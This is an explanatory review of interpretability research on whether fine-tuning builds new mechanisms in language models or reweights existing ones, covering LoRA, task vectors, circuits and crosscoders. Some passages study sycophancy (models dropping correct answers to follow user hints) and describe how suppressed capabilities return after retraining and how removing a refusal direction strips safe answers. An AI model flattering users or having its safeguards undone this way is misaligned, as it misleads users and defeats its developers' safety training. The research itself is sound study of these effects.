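# Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms in language models or mostly reweight existing ones?

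## What fine-tuning does to a model, and how small the change in its weights is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers usually train one in two stages. The first, pretraining, trains the network to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and produces a base model. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller dataset, or with a reward, to make the base model more useful, for example as a chat assistant or for solving mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

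Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten to a thousand times lower than pretraining does. Yet the model's behaviour can change a great deal. They ask whether fine-tuning gives a model entirely new capabilities or only adjusts the ones it already had.

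Fine-tuning might build new mechanisms inside the network, or it might reweight existing ones, changing when they run and how strongly. The difference matters for safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests should be hard to undo if it dismantles the mechanisms that produced the dangerous answers, but if it only suppresses them, a little further training might reactivate them. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms in small artificial models, where it mostly added a thin "wrapper" over a capability that survived underneath.

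### The parts of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of language models, stresses that this addition makes analysis possible, because the final vector is a sum and researchers can ask what each component added to it.

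Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, then copies some information from them. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately and consist of many simple units called neurons. A component's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. They differ with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

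A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, such as "this text is in French". Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature.

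A circuit is a set of connected components that is enough to carry out some task. Researchers usually test whether a component belongs to a circuit with activation patching. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of Italy is" but replace one attention head's activation with that head's activation from a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that head was carrying the identity of the country. Researchers can also swap activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version if the two have the same architecture.

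### What would count as new

"New mechanism" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may say little about another.

A new mechanism can mean a new component or feature. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no heads or layers, so a new component is an existing head or neuron that does something it did not do before. Evidence of a new feature would be a direction that demonstrably drives the fine-tuned model's behaviour and that nobody can find in the base model on any kind of input. If the direction appears in the base model on other text, or appears more weakly, fine-tuning has reused it.

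A new mechanism can also consist of new connections between old components. In that case, the heads and features do the same work in both models, but patching along the path between two of them changes the answer in the fine-tuned model and has no effect in the base model.

It can also mean a new ability, where the fine-tuned model solves problems that the base model fails on under every reasonable prompt and over many attempts. One failed prompt is weak evidence that the base model lacks the ability, because the model may not continue the text with an answer even when it could produce one.

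Fine-tuning might give a model a new ability without creating any new feature, by adding a connection between two existing components. It might also create a new feature that only makes the model's prose more polite.

### A few hundred numbers

The oldest evidence on this question comes from the weights alone. If fine-tuning had to build many new mechanisms, we would expect it to need many adjustable parameters.

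Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how many it needs. They froze a pretrained model, drew up a fixed random rule P for spreading a short list of numbers across all the weights, and trained only the short list:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

Here θ₀ denotes the pretrained weights and v is a list of d trainable numbers. The task's intrinsic dimension is estimated as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, and a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the estimate was 207, or 322 with a cruder version of the method. For a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples, it was 774. Two hundred numbers fit in less than a kilobyte, which is very little room to describe how to compare the meanings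 of sentences, so most of that description must already be in the base model.

The way intrinsic dimension changes with pretraining and model size is more persuasive evidence of reuse than the headline number. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Both results are what we would expect if fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, because a model that already has more of what a task needs should need less change. Still, the 90% threshold is lenient. If a model reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning, 76.5% is enough to pass, and random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. Classifying sentence pairs is also very different from what people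 now fine-tune models to do.

### LoRA and task vectors

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned the idea into a practical method, which is now a standard way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, which makes 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.39% as many as in W. The rank also limits the correction, which depends on at most eight directions in its input and changes the output along at most eight directions. Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million numbers for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The model scored 73.4% on translating questions into database queries, against 73.8% with full fine-tuning. Even rank 1 did well on the tasks they tried.

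Hu and colleagues then compared the correction with the matrix it corrects, W. In one middle layer of GPT-3, W already contained the correction's directions more strongly than random ones, though far more weakly than its own dominant directions. At rank 4, the correction amplified them by a factor of about 21.5. Hu and colleagues read this as amplifying features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised, which is reweighting almost by definition. But they measured only one matrix in one layer, and amplifying a faint direction more than twentyfold is a borderline case between strengthening a feature and creating one. They also didn't expect a low rank to suffice for every task, and gave the counterexample of a task in a language absent from pretraining.

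In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. One can scale this vector and add it to a model's weights or subtract it from them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from the original 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Subtracting the task vector therefore weakened something the base model did before any fine-tuning, which is easier to explain if the fine-tuning had strengthened existing mechanisms than if it had built a separate source of toxicity.

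Task vectors can also be combined. Adding two of them to an image model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Because the changes can be added together with so little loss of accuracy, fine-tuning probably did not rebuild much of the model, though these were image classifiers and not language models.

### How few weights reinforcement learning needs

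More recent work has studied reinforcement learning, the method used to train current reasoning models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, and it scored as well as the first one or better.

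Reinforcement learning can make a complex change to a model while changing few of its weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had nearly full rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. In a model with 70 billion weights, the 4.8% that changed is still more than three billion weights.

Second, many of the weights that appear unchanged do so because of rounding. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight are lost. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that the training signal reaches nearly all the weights, but most single steps are too small to change the stored values. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to the format. They got lower figures for reinforcement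 learning, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

So the gap between the two kinds of training is real, but the exact percentages mean little. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds the gap, but with most changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across layers. Both studies used the fixed cut-off that Zhu and colleagues criticise.

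The gap seems to come from the training text more than from reinforcement learning itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91% of the weights did not change. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A model that learns from its own outputs has less to change, since it could already produce them. The base model also influences which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict.

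The most extreme result comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they shrank LoRA until a whole update could be a handful of numbers shared across layers. Training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Their explanation is that a worked example forces the model to absorb every detail of the text, relevant or not, while a reward carries only a few bits about what succeeded.

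A method for solving word problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had one. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed only the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. But the result is narrower than the paper's title. The starting model had already been fine-tuned. In a second set of experiments it began at 88.2% and rose to 91.8%, so part of the 15-point gain may reflect the test setup. Llama models responded much less to tiny updates, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Small updates also did not always match large ones. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a mathematics version of Qwen scored 26.7% with 392 trained numbers and 40% with full fine-tuning. Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability at all is a separate dispute, which depends on what base models can do over many attempts.

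### Why a small update does not settle the question

These experiments show that a small change can be enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning makes that change. The 13-number method changes each weight matrix along its dominant directions, while Zhu and colleagues found that unrestricted reinforcement learning mostly avoids those directions, so two updates can reach similar scores by changing the weights in different ways.

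Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change a model's weights differently. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix links them. After full fine-tuning, the top-ranked directions closely matched those of the base model. After LoRA, which makes a smaller update, they often included directions unlike any single one in the base model, which the researchers called intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B these appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, and in the mathematics model they were gone at rank 2048.

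It is less clear that intruder dimensions are new mechanisms in any interesting sense. In one mathematics model, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to general language prediction. Most of these intruders' strength therefore did little for the task and harmed general language prediction. An intruder may also be a blend of many old directions that doesn't resemble any one of them, which would fit with the amplification that Hu and colleagues measured.

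Despite these doubts, a small weight change could either create a new mechanism or adjust an existing one. Even a rank-1 correction reads one direction and writes another, and the base model need not have used either. If it had used both but never linked them, the correction has made a new connection between existing parts. A correction of the same size might instead lower the threshold for a behaviour that the base model rarely showed, so that it now appears in every conversation. This would transform what users see without adding a new mechanism. The number of changed weights is the same in each case, so distinguishing them requires examining what those weights compute.

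## Circuits before and after fine-tuning

It is easier to tell whether fine-tuning has changed a mechanism if we know what the mechanism was beforehand. Nobody knows the mechanisms behind most of what a large language model does, so Jain and colleagues worked with models small enough to control. They built some with Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a network's weights, so the researchers had written the initial mechanism themselves. They trained others, with about 3 million weights each, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. These models learned simple tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string.

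### Counting a's and adding one

Suppose a model can count a's, and we fine-tune it to count b's on strings that all have exactly one more b than a's. The model can succeed on this data either by learning to count b's or by continuing to count a's and adding 1. For a string with three a's and four b's, both methods give 4. For a string with two a's and five b's, counting a's and adding 1 gives 3 instead of 5.

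Models pretrained on very few questions about counting b's (one counting question in a thousand) learned the shortcut during fine-tuning, so they did well on strings that fitted the pattern and badly on the rest. Models pretrained on more of these questions learned to count b's properly, as long as the fine-tuning data included some exceptions to the pattern. In the shortcut models, the old mechanism still computes most of the answer, and the wrapper adds 1 to its result.

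If this account is right, deleting the wrapper should restore the old skill. The researchers looked for the neurons that most interfered with counting a's, and setting just 5 to 15 of them to zero restored that skill and lowered accuracy at counting b's. In a Tracr model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%.

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. In most settings, a probe could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence than the pruning, because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

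The last test was reverse fine-tuning, which means training the model on its original task again and measuring how quickly the skill returns. Models that had practised counting b's in pretraining recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcut models took about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The well-practised models were therefore much faster than this baseline, but the shortcut models, which are the ones that supposedly have a wrapper, were only modestly faster.

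Trying harder to remove the skill made little difference. In one version, fine-tuning taught the model to give the number of b's whenever the question asked for a's. Reverse fine-tuning brought the old skill back about as quickly as before. In another, pretraining taught the model several symbols for "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. The model then failed to count a's when the question used that symbol but could still count them perfectly when the question used another, provided pretraining had included enough practice with b's.

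The wrapper result has limits because most of these experiments used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, and many gave the model an easy shortcut. Without a shortcut, a Tracr model failed to learn to count b's at a low learning rate, but at a higher one its attention began to focus on the b's, a real change in what that component does. At the highest learning rate, reverse fine-tuning could no longer restore the old skill. Fine-tuning can therefore damage or rewrite a mechanism, depending on the learning rate and whether a shortcut is available.

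### Stories without twists

Next, in a more realistic test, the same researchers trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts could ask for particular features, such as a plot twist. The researchers used three methods to fine-tune the models not to write twists, then trained them on stories with twists again.

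After 30 steps of this retraining, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had a twist. A control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining reached only 31% after the same training. This suggests that fine-tuning had hidden the skill without deleting it.

However, several of the models had never stopped writing twists. Before any retraining, the share of stories with a twist ranged from 12% to 69%, depending on the method. A fairer comparison uses only the two models that started at 12%, like the control. Their fine-tuning data had included prompts that asked for a twist, paired with stories that had none. These two models reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps, then 81% and 69% after 300, when the control was at 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned models therefore kept a head start, but a smaller one than the headline range suggests.

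### Which box is the apple in?

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. In this task, the prompt describes the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

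Llama-7B got 66% of these questions right. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%, although their training data didn't mention boxes. Goat's fine-tuning used LoRA, while FLoat's adjusted all the weights. The researchers wanted to know whether arithmetic training had given these models a better circuit for the task.

They found that Llama's circuit consists of 72 attention heads in four groups:

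- **Structure readers** (5 heads) work at the point where the prompt first mentions Box F, and seem to collect information about that part of the list. The researchers could not establish exactly what these heads do.
- **Position detectors** (20 heads) work at the second mention of Box F, near the end of the prompt. They use this information to represent where in the list the right object is.
- **Position transmitters** (7 heads) carry that position to the last word of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer.
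- **Value fetchers** (40 heads) use the position to look back at the right object and copy it into the answer.

The model therefore finds the apple mainly by its place in the list. To test this, the researchers took activations from the two position groups on a prompt whose answer was the third object and inserted them into a run on a different prompt. The model then tended to name the third object in the new list, even though the question was about another box.

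They then tested whether the same heads perform the task after fine-tuning. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over many prompts, so that only the circuit's heads could carry information about the boxes in the current prompt. They did this with Llama's 72-head circuit and with a circuit they found separately in Goat.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only | Goat's 175 heads only |
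|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama's circuit reached almost 90% of the whole model's accuracy in both arithmetic models, while random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. The circuit did better in those models than in Llama itself, so fine-tuning had improved how well it worked.

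But the circuits that the researchers found in Goat and FLoat were larger, with 175 heads each compared with Llama's 72. Group by group, they contained 54 of those 72 heads, so they are only roughly supersets of Llama's circuit. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the existing mechanism, but they say it also adds components.

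There are two reasons to doubt that the added heads are new mechanisms. First, the search method does not determine how large a circuit should be. The researchers started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat, then removed those that contributed little, so some of the difference in size comes from those starting numbers. Second, the 175 heads in Goat's circuit scored 77% when run on their own inside the original Llama, higher than the full Llama model's score. At least some of the added heads must therefore have been useful for this task before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that other heads in Llama make the right answer less likely, and that switching them off helped.

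They developed cross-model activation patching to find out which part of the circuit had improved. They ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama to Goat's accuracy. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially.

The transplant worked without any translation between the two models, so they must represent positions and objects in much the same way. The result is weaker evidence of where fine-tuning made its improvements. A late head's output depends on everything the earlier layers computed, so a transplant from Goat's value fetchers also includes any improvements from earlier in Goat.

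### Tasks that the base model gets wrong

Llama could already answer two-thirds of the box questions, but fine-tuning might work differently when the base model mostly fails. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five kinds of mathematics problem, mainly with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. A standard LoRA setup raised Pythia's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500 from 9.9% to 69.7%. Its accuracy on continuing number sequences rose from 15.7% to 92.7%.

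The researchers treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge is a route by which one node's output reaches another. They estimated each edge's importance by how much the model's output would change if that edge carried activations from a slightly different problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and repeated this at several points during fine-tuning.

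The nodes in the circuit stayed fairly similar. The edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, relative to their initial number. Most of these changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the connections into a new circuit, and they contrast this with the finding that it mostly strengthens an old one.

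The changed edges seem to matter for learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model again and gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the same number of extra weights to five random layers.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The entity-tracking and mathematics studies reach different conclusions, but their measurements are compatible. Both found that the set of components stays fairly stable. Wang and colleagues found large changes in the edges, which the entity-tracking study's overlap figures don't measure because they count only heads. A head can have many edges and stays in the circuit as long as enough of them matter, so we should expect edges to change more than nodes.

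The methods also differ in whether a circuit can grow. Circuits in the entity-tracking study could, but Wang and colleagues always kept 5% of the edges, so an edge could enter the circuit only if another left. If fine-tuning made extra components useful, the entity-tracking method would show a larger circuit, while Wang and colleagues' method would show some edges replacing others.

The choice of task also affects the comparison. In the mathematics study, a circuit counts as faithful if it reproduces the model's output, correct or not. When the base model gets nine in ten problems wrong, its circuit mostly produces wrong answers. A circuit that produces right answers would probably have different connections.

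The remaining disagreement is about what counts as "new". The residual stream already links each component to all the later ones, so fine-tuning does not add edges. An edge enters the circuit when its estimated importance passes a cut-off, and it may have had a weaker effect in the base model. Ranking the edges cannot rule out that earlier effect, so it cannot show that a connection is new.

One of the researchers' comparisons suggests that their standard for a new circuit is low. They repeated the experiment with IA3, a fine-tuning method that only learns scaling factors for activations the model already computes. The edges changed less than with LoRA, but the researchers still describe the result as a new circuit. A new circuit in this sense can therefore be a case of reweighting.

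Their results still show that a model can go from mostly failing at a task to mostly succeeding while using many of the same components, with large changes in which connections matter most. We would expect this if fine-tuning often connects existing components in new ways, but the results don't rule out the simpler explanation that it strengthens existing connections.

### One circuit through several stages of training

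Developers usually fine-tune an assistant in several stages, and comparing the first model with the last cannot show which stage caused which change. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed one behaviour through these stages, the tendency of language models to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. A common explanation is that fine-tuning creates sycophancy, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer agreement.

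The researchers used multiple-choice questions and four kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer from the model itself. In three fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they reset eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the hints had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, resetting the best eight heads reversed only 44%, so the mechanism is not equally concentrated in every model.

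These heads seem to follow hints before any fine-tuning. In plain text, most of the base models already often abandoned correct answers to follow hints, and fine-tuning significantly reduced this in four of six models. In chat format, most base models rarely answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to abandon. A comparison in that format can therefore make it seem as if fine-tuning created the problem.

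Gupta and colleagues also copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into a fine-tuned model. These weights help determine what a head attends to and what it outputs. If fine-tuning had built the behaviour into these weights, replacing them should have removed it. But the fine-tuned model still gave in on 81% to 82% of test questions, compared with 80% before the replacement. This does not rule out changes elsewhere in the network, since these heads still received their input from fine-tuned layers.

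Very little training is enough to make a base model follow hints in chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints, Llama-3.1-8B followed the hints on 86% to 94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads previously identified in Meta's chat version of the model reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. The 200 unrelated conversations seem much more likely to have taught the model to use this circuit in a new format than to have built it.

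Reinforcement learning, the last training stage, made hints more effective in two open models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In one set of tests, it increased a hint's effect on the probability of the wrong answer by about 7 percentage points in both models. The researchers then swapped attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, between the versions from before and after this stage. Swapping them in six middle layers, without changing any weights, moved each version 61% to 73% of the way towards the other. Much of the change from reinforcement learning was therefore in the attention patterns.

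Some of the controls failed. The researchers had required in advance that the six layers have more than twice the effect of any control set. In Tulu, two random sets of layers had about as large an effect as the chosen ones, moving 63% to 74% of the difference. The researchers attribute this to layer 17, which was in both sets and contains one of the circuit's most important heads. They then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out all layers with known circuit heads, and none moved as much as 30%. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results and tested it on the same questions. Across the whole study, they list thirteen criteria set in advance that their results did not meet.

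The circuit also matters much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, resetting the circuit's heads reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. In Llama-3.1-8B, resetting them reversed only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set of heads. The circuit may have more to do with choosing between lettered options than with agreeing with users in ordinary conversation.

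## Features in base and chat models

To study a circuit, researchers have to choose a task first. Sparse autoencoders let them compare thousands or millions of features across two models without choosing one. The autoencoder's encoder computes a strength z for every latent (candidate feature) in its dictionary, setting most of these to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation x from the latents' directions d, weighted by these strengths:

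x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. One way to shorten the sum is to keep only the largest strengths. For example, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 latents and kept 100 of them for each token.

### Does the base model's dictionary still work?

In Mistral-7B, a dictionary of features learned from the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations fairly well, which suggests that chat training didn't replace most of the features. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations in a middle layer of the chat model, the text-prediction loss (lower is better) is 1.80. The loss is 1.78 with a dictionary trained on the chat model itself and 1.70 with no replacement, while setting the activations to zero raises it to 10.37. However, the base model's dictionary explains only 61% of the variance in the activations,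 compared with 69% for the chat model's dictionary.

These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token. The base model's dictionary reconstructs them poorly. The transfer also fails in the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base and chat models' weights differ more than usual.

Galichin and colleagues tested six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths each. When they kept the base model but switched from web text to chat text, the variance that the dictionaries left unexplained rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The change of text therefore had a larger effect than the fine-tuning, which is good evidence that most features survive fine-tuning.

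However, good average reconstruction could hide a few new features. If a new feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for half the variance on those tokens, missing it completely would lower the average variance explained by only 0.05 percentage points. A dictionary with far more directions than the activation has dimensions can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that score well on reconstruction but recover known features poorly. Some autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

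### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, developed a way to search for new features directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input, it computes one set of strengths f and uses it to rebuild both models' activations, but each latent has a separate direction for each model:

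base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

chat activation ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

If the base model never uses a concept, its vector for that latent should shrink to zero length. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the longer of the two)

A score of 0.5 means the latent matters equally in both models, 0 means only the base model uses it, and 1 means only the chat model does.

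Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand seemed exclusive to each model, and the models shared the rest. Taken at face value, this result would mean that fine-tuning added less than 1% of the features.

Most shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. But for a few thousand, the two directions were barely related or opposed, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, which makes it less likely that each is a concept learned in fine-tuning.

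In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text. They reproduced this in artificial data where they knew the true features. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, training favors an exclusive latent only if it covers several features at once. Setting aside some latents for common shared features made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

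They also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, often active in similar contexts. This would be surprising if fine-tuning had only added features. One possible explanation, suggested by the artificial data, is that a crosscoder may split a single concept into two exclusive latents if the models use it on slightly different inputs.

### Latents that only look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced many false "chat-only" latents to the way crosscoders enforce sparsity. The original version adds an L1 penalty equal to each latent's strength times the sum of its two vectors' lengths. The penalty causes two problems, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

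Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with a strength of 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and let the penalty be 0.6 per unit of length. For a true strength s, training then looks for the length n that minimises

(s − n)² + 0.6n

The best length is s − 0.3, or zero if that would be negative. This gives 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The true strengths give a score of 0.85, but the learned lengths give 1. The latent therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength.

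Latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents one existing concept as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2. Two exclusive latents, each with one vector of length 1, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

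To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a latent's chat direction, find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, and divide this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3, which shows that the base model also has the concept, although this was not visible from the vector lengths. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

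Their remedy, a BatchTopK crosscoder, limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength. One shared latent then counts less towards the limit than two exclusive ones, and nothing pushes a weak vector to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK version's chat-only latents passed.

### What the chat model does have

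The latents that survive are much easier to understand. One is active when a user says that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. For example, one responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes.

These latents also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations in a middle layer, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 latents that scored as most chat-specific and split them in half. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

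About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone reproduced chat behaviour at least as well as adding the more specific half of the latents. Much of the chat behaviour therefore depends on what the model computes at these markers, which a base model is unlikely to use in the same way.

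The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole answers, adding all its latents closed 59% of the gap, and its reconstruction error contained at least as much relevant information as the latents did. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) instead trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, and it closed 88% of the gap. The number of chat-only latents in a crosscoder is therefore a poor estimate of how much fine-tuning changed.

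### New features, or old ones in new places?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that they cannot tell whether chat training created a latent or made an existing one active on different inputs. Suppose both models represent "this request is dangerous" with the same direction, but only the chat model activates it on politely worded requests. Even an ideal crosscoder would have a chat-only latent for the polite requests, because the base model doesn't activate the direction on them. This would still be reuse, since the direction already existed in the base model.

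Galichin and colleagues argue that such reuse, which they call feature drift, explains much of the change. They ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most. The base model's dictionary could still reconstruct the chat model's activations on these tokens, but only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Some of this difference may come from near-duplicate latents replacing each other, so the low overlap probably exaggerates how much the underlying concepts changed.

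Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more persuasive. A single direction in the chat model largely controls whether it refuses. The researchers tried to rebuild this direction from 64 latents in the base model's dictionary, choosing those whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model reduced the share of safe answers from about 100% to 10%, as effectively as removing the real one. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When they instead chose latents by activity in the base model, the rebuilt direction worked much less well, and only 5 of the 64 latents were the same.

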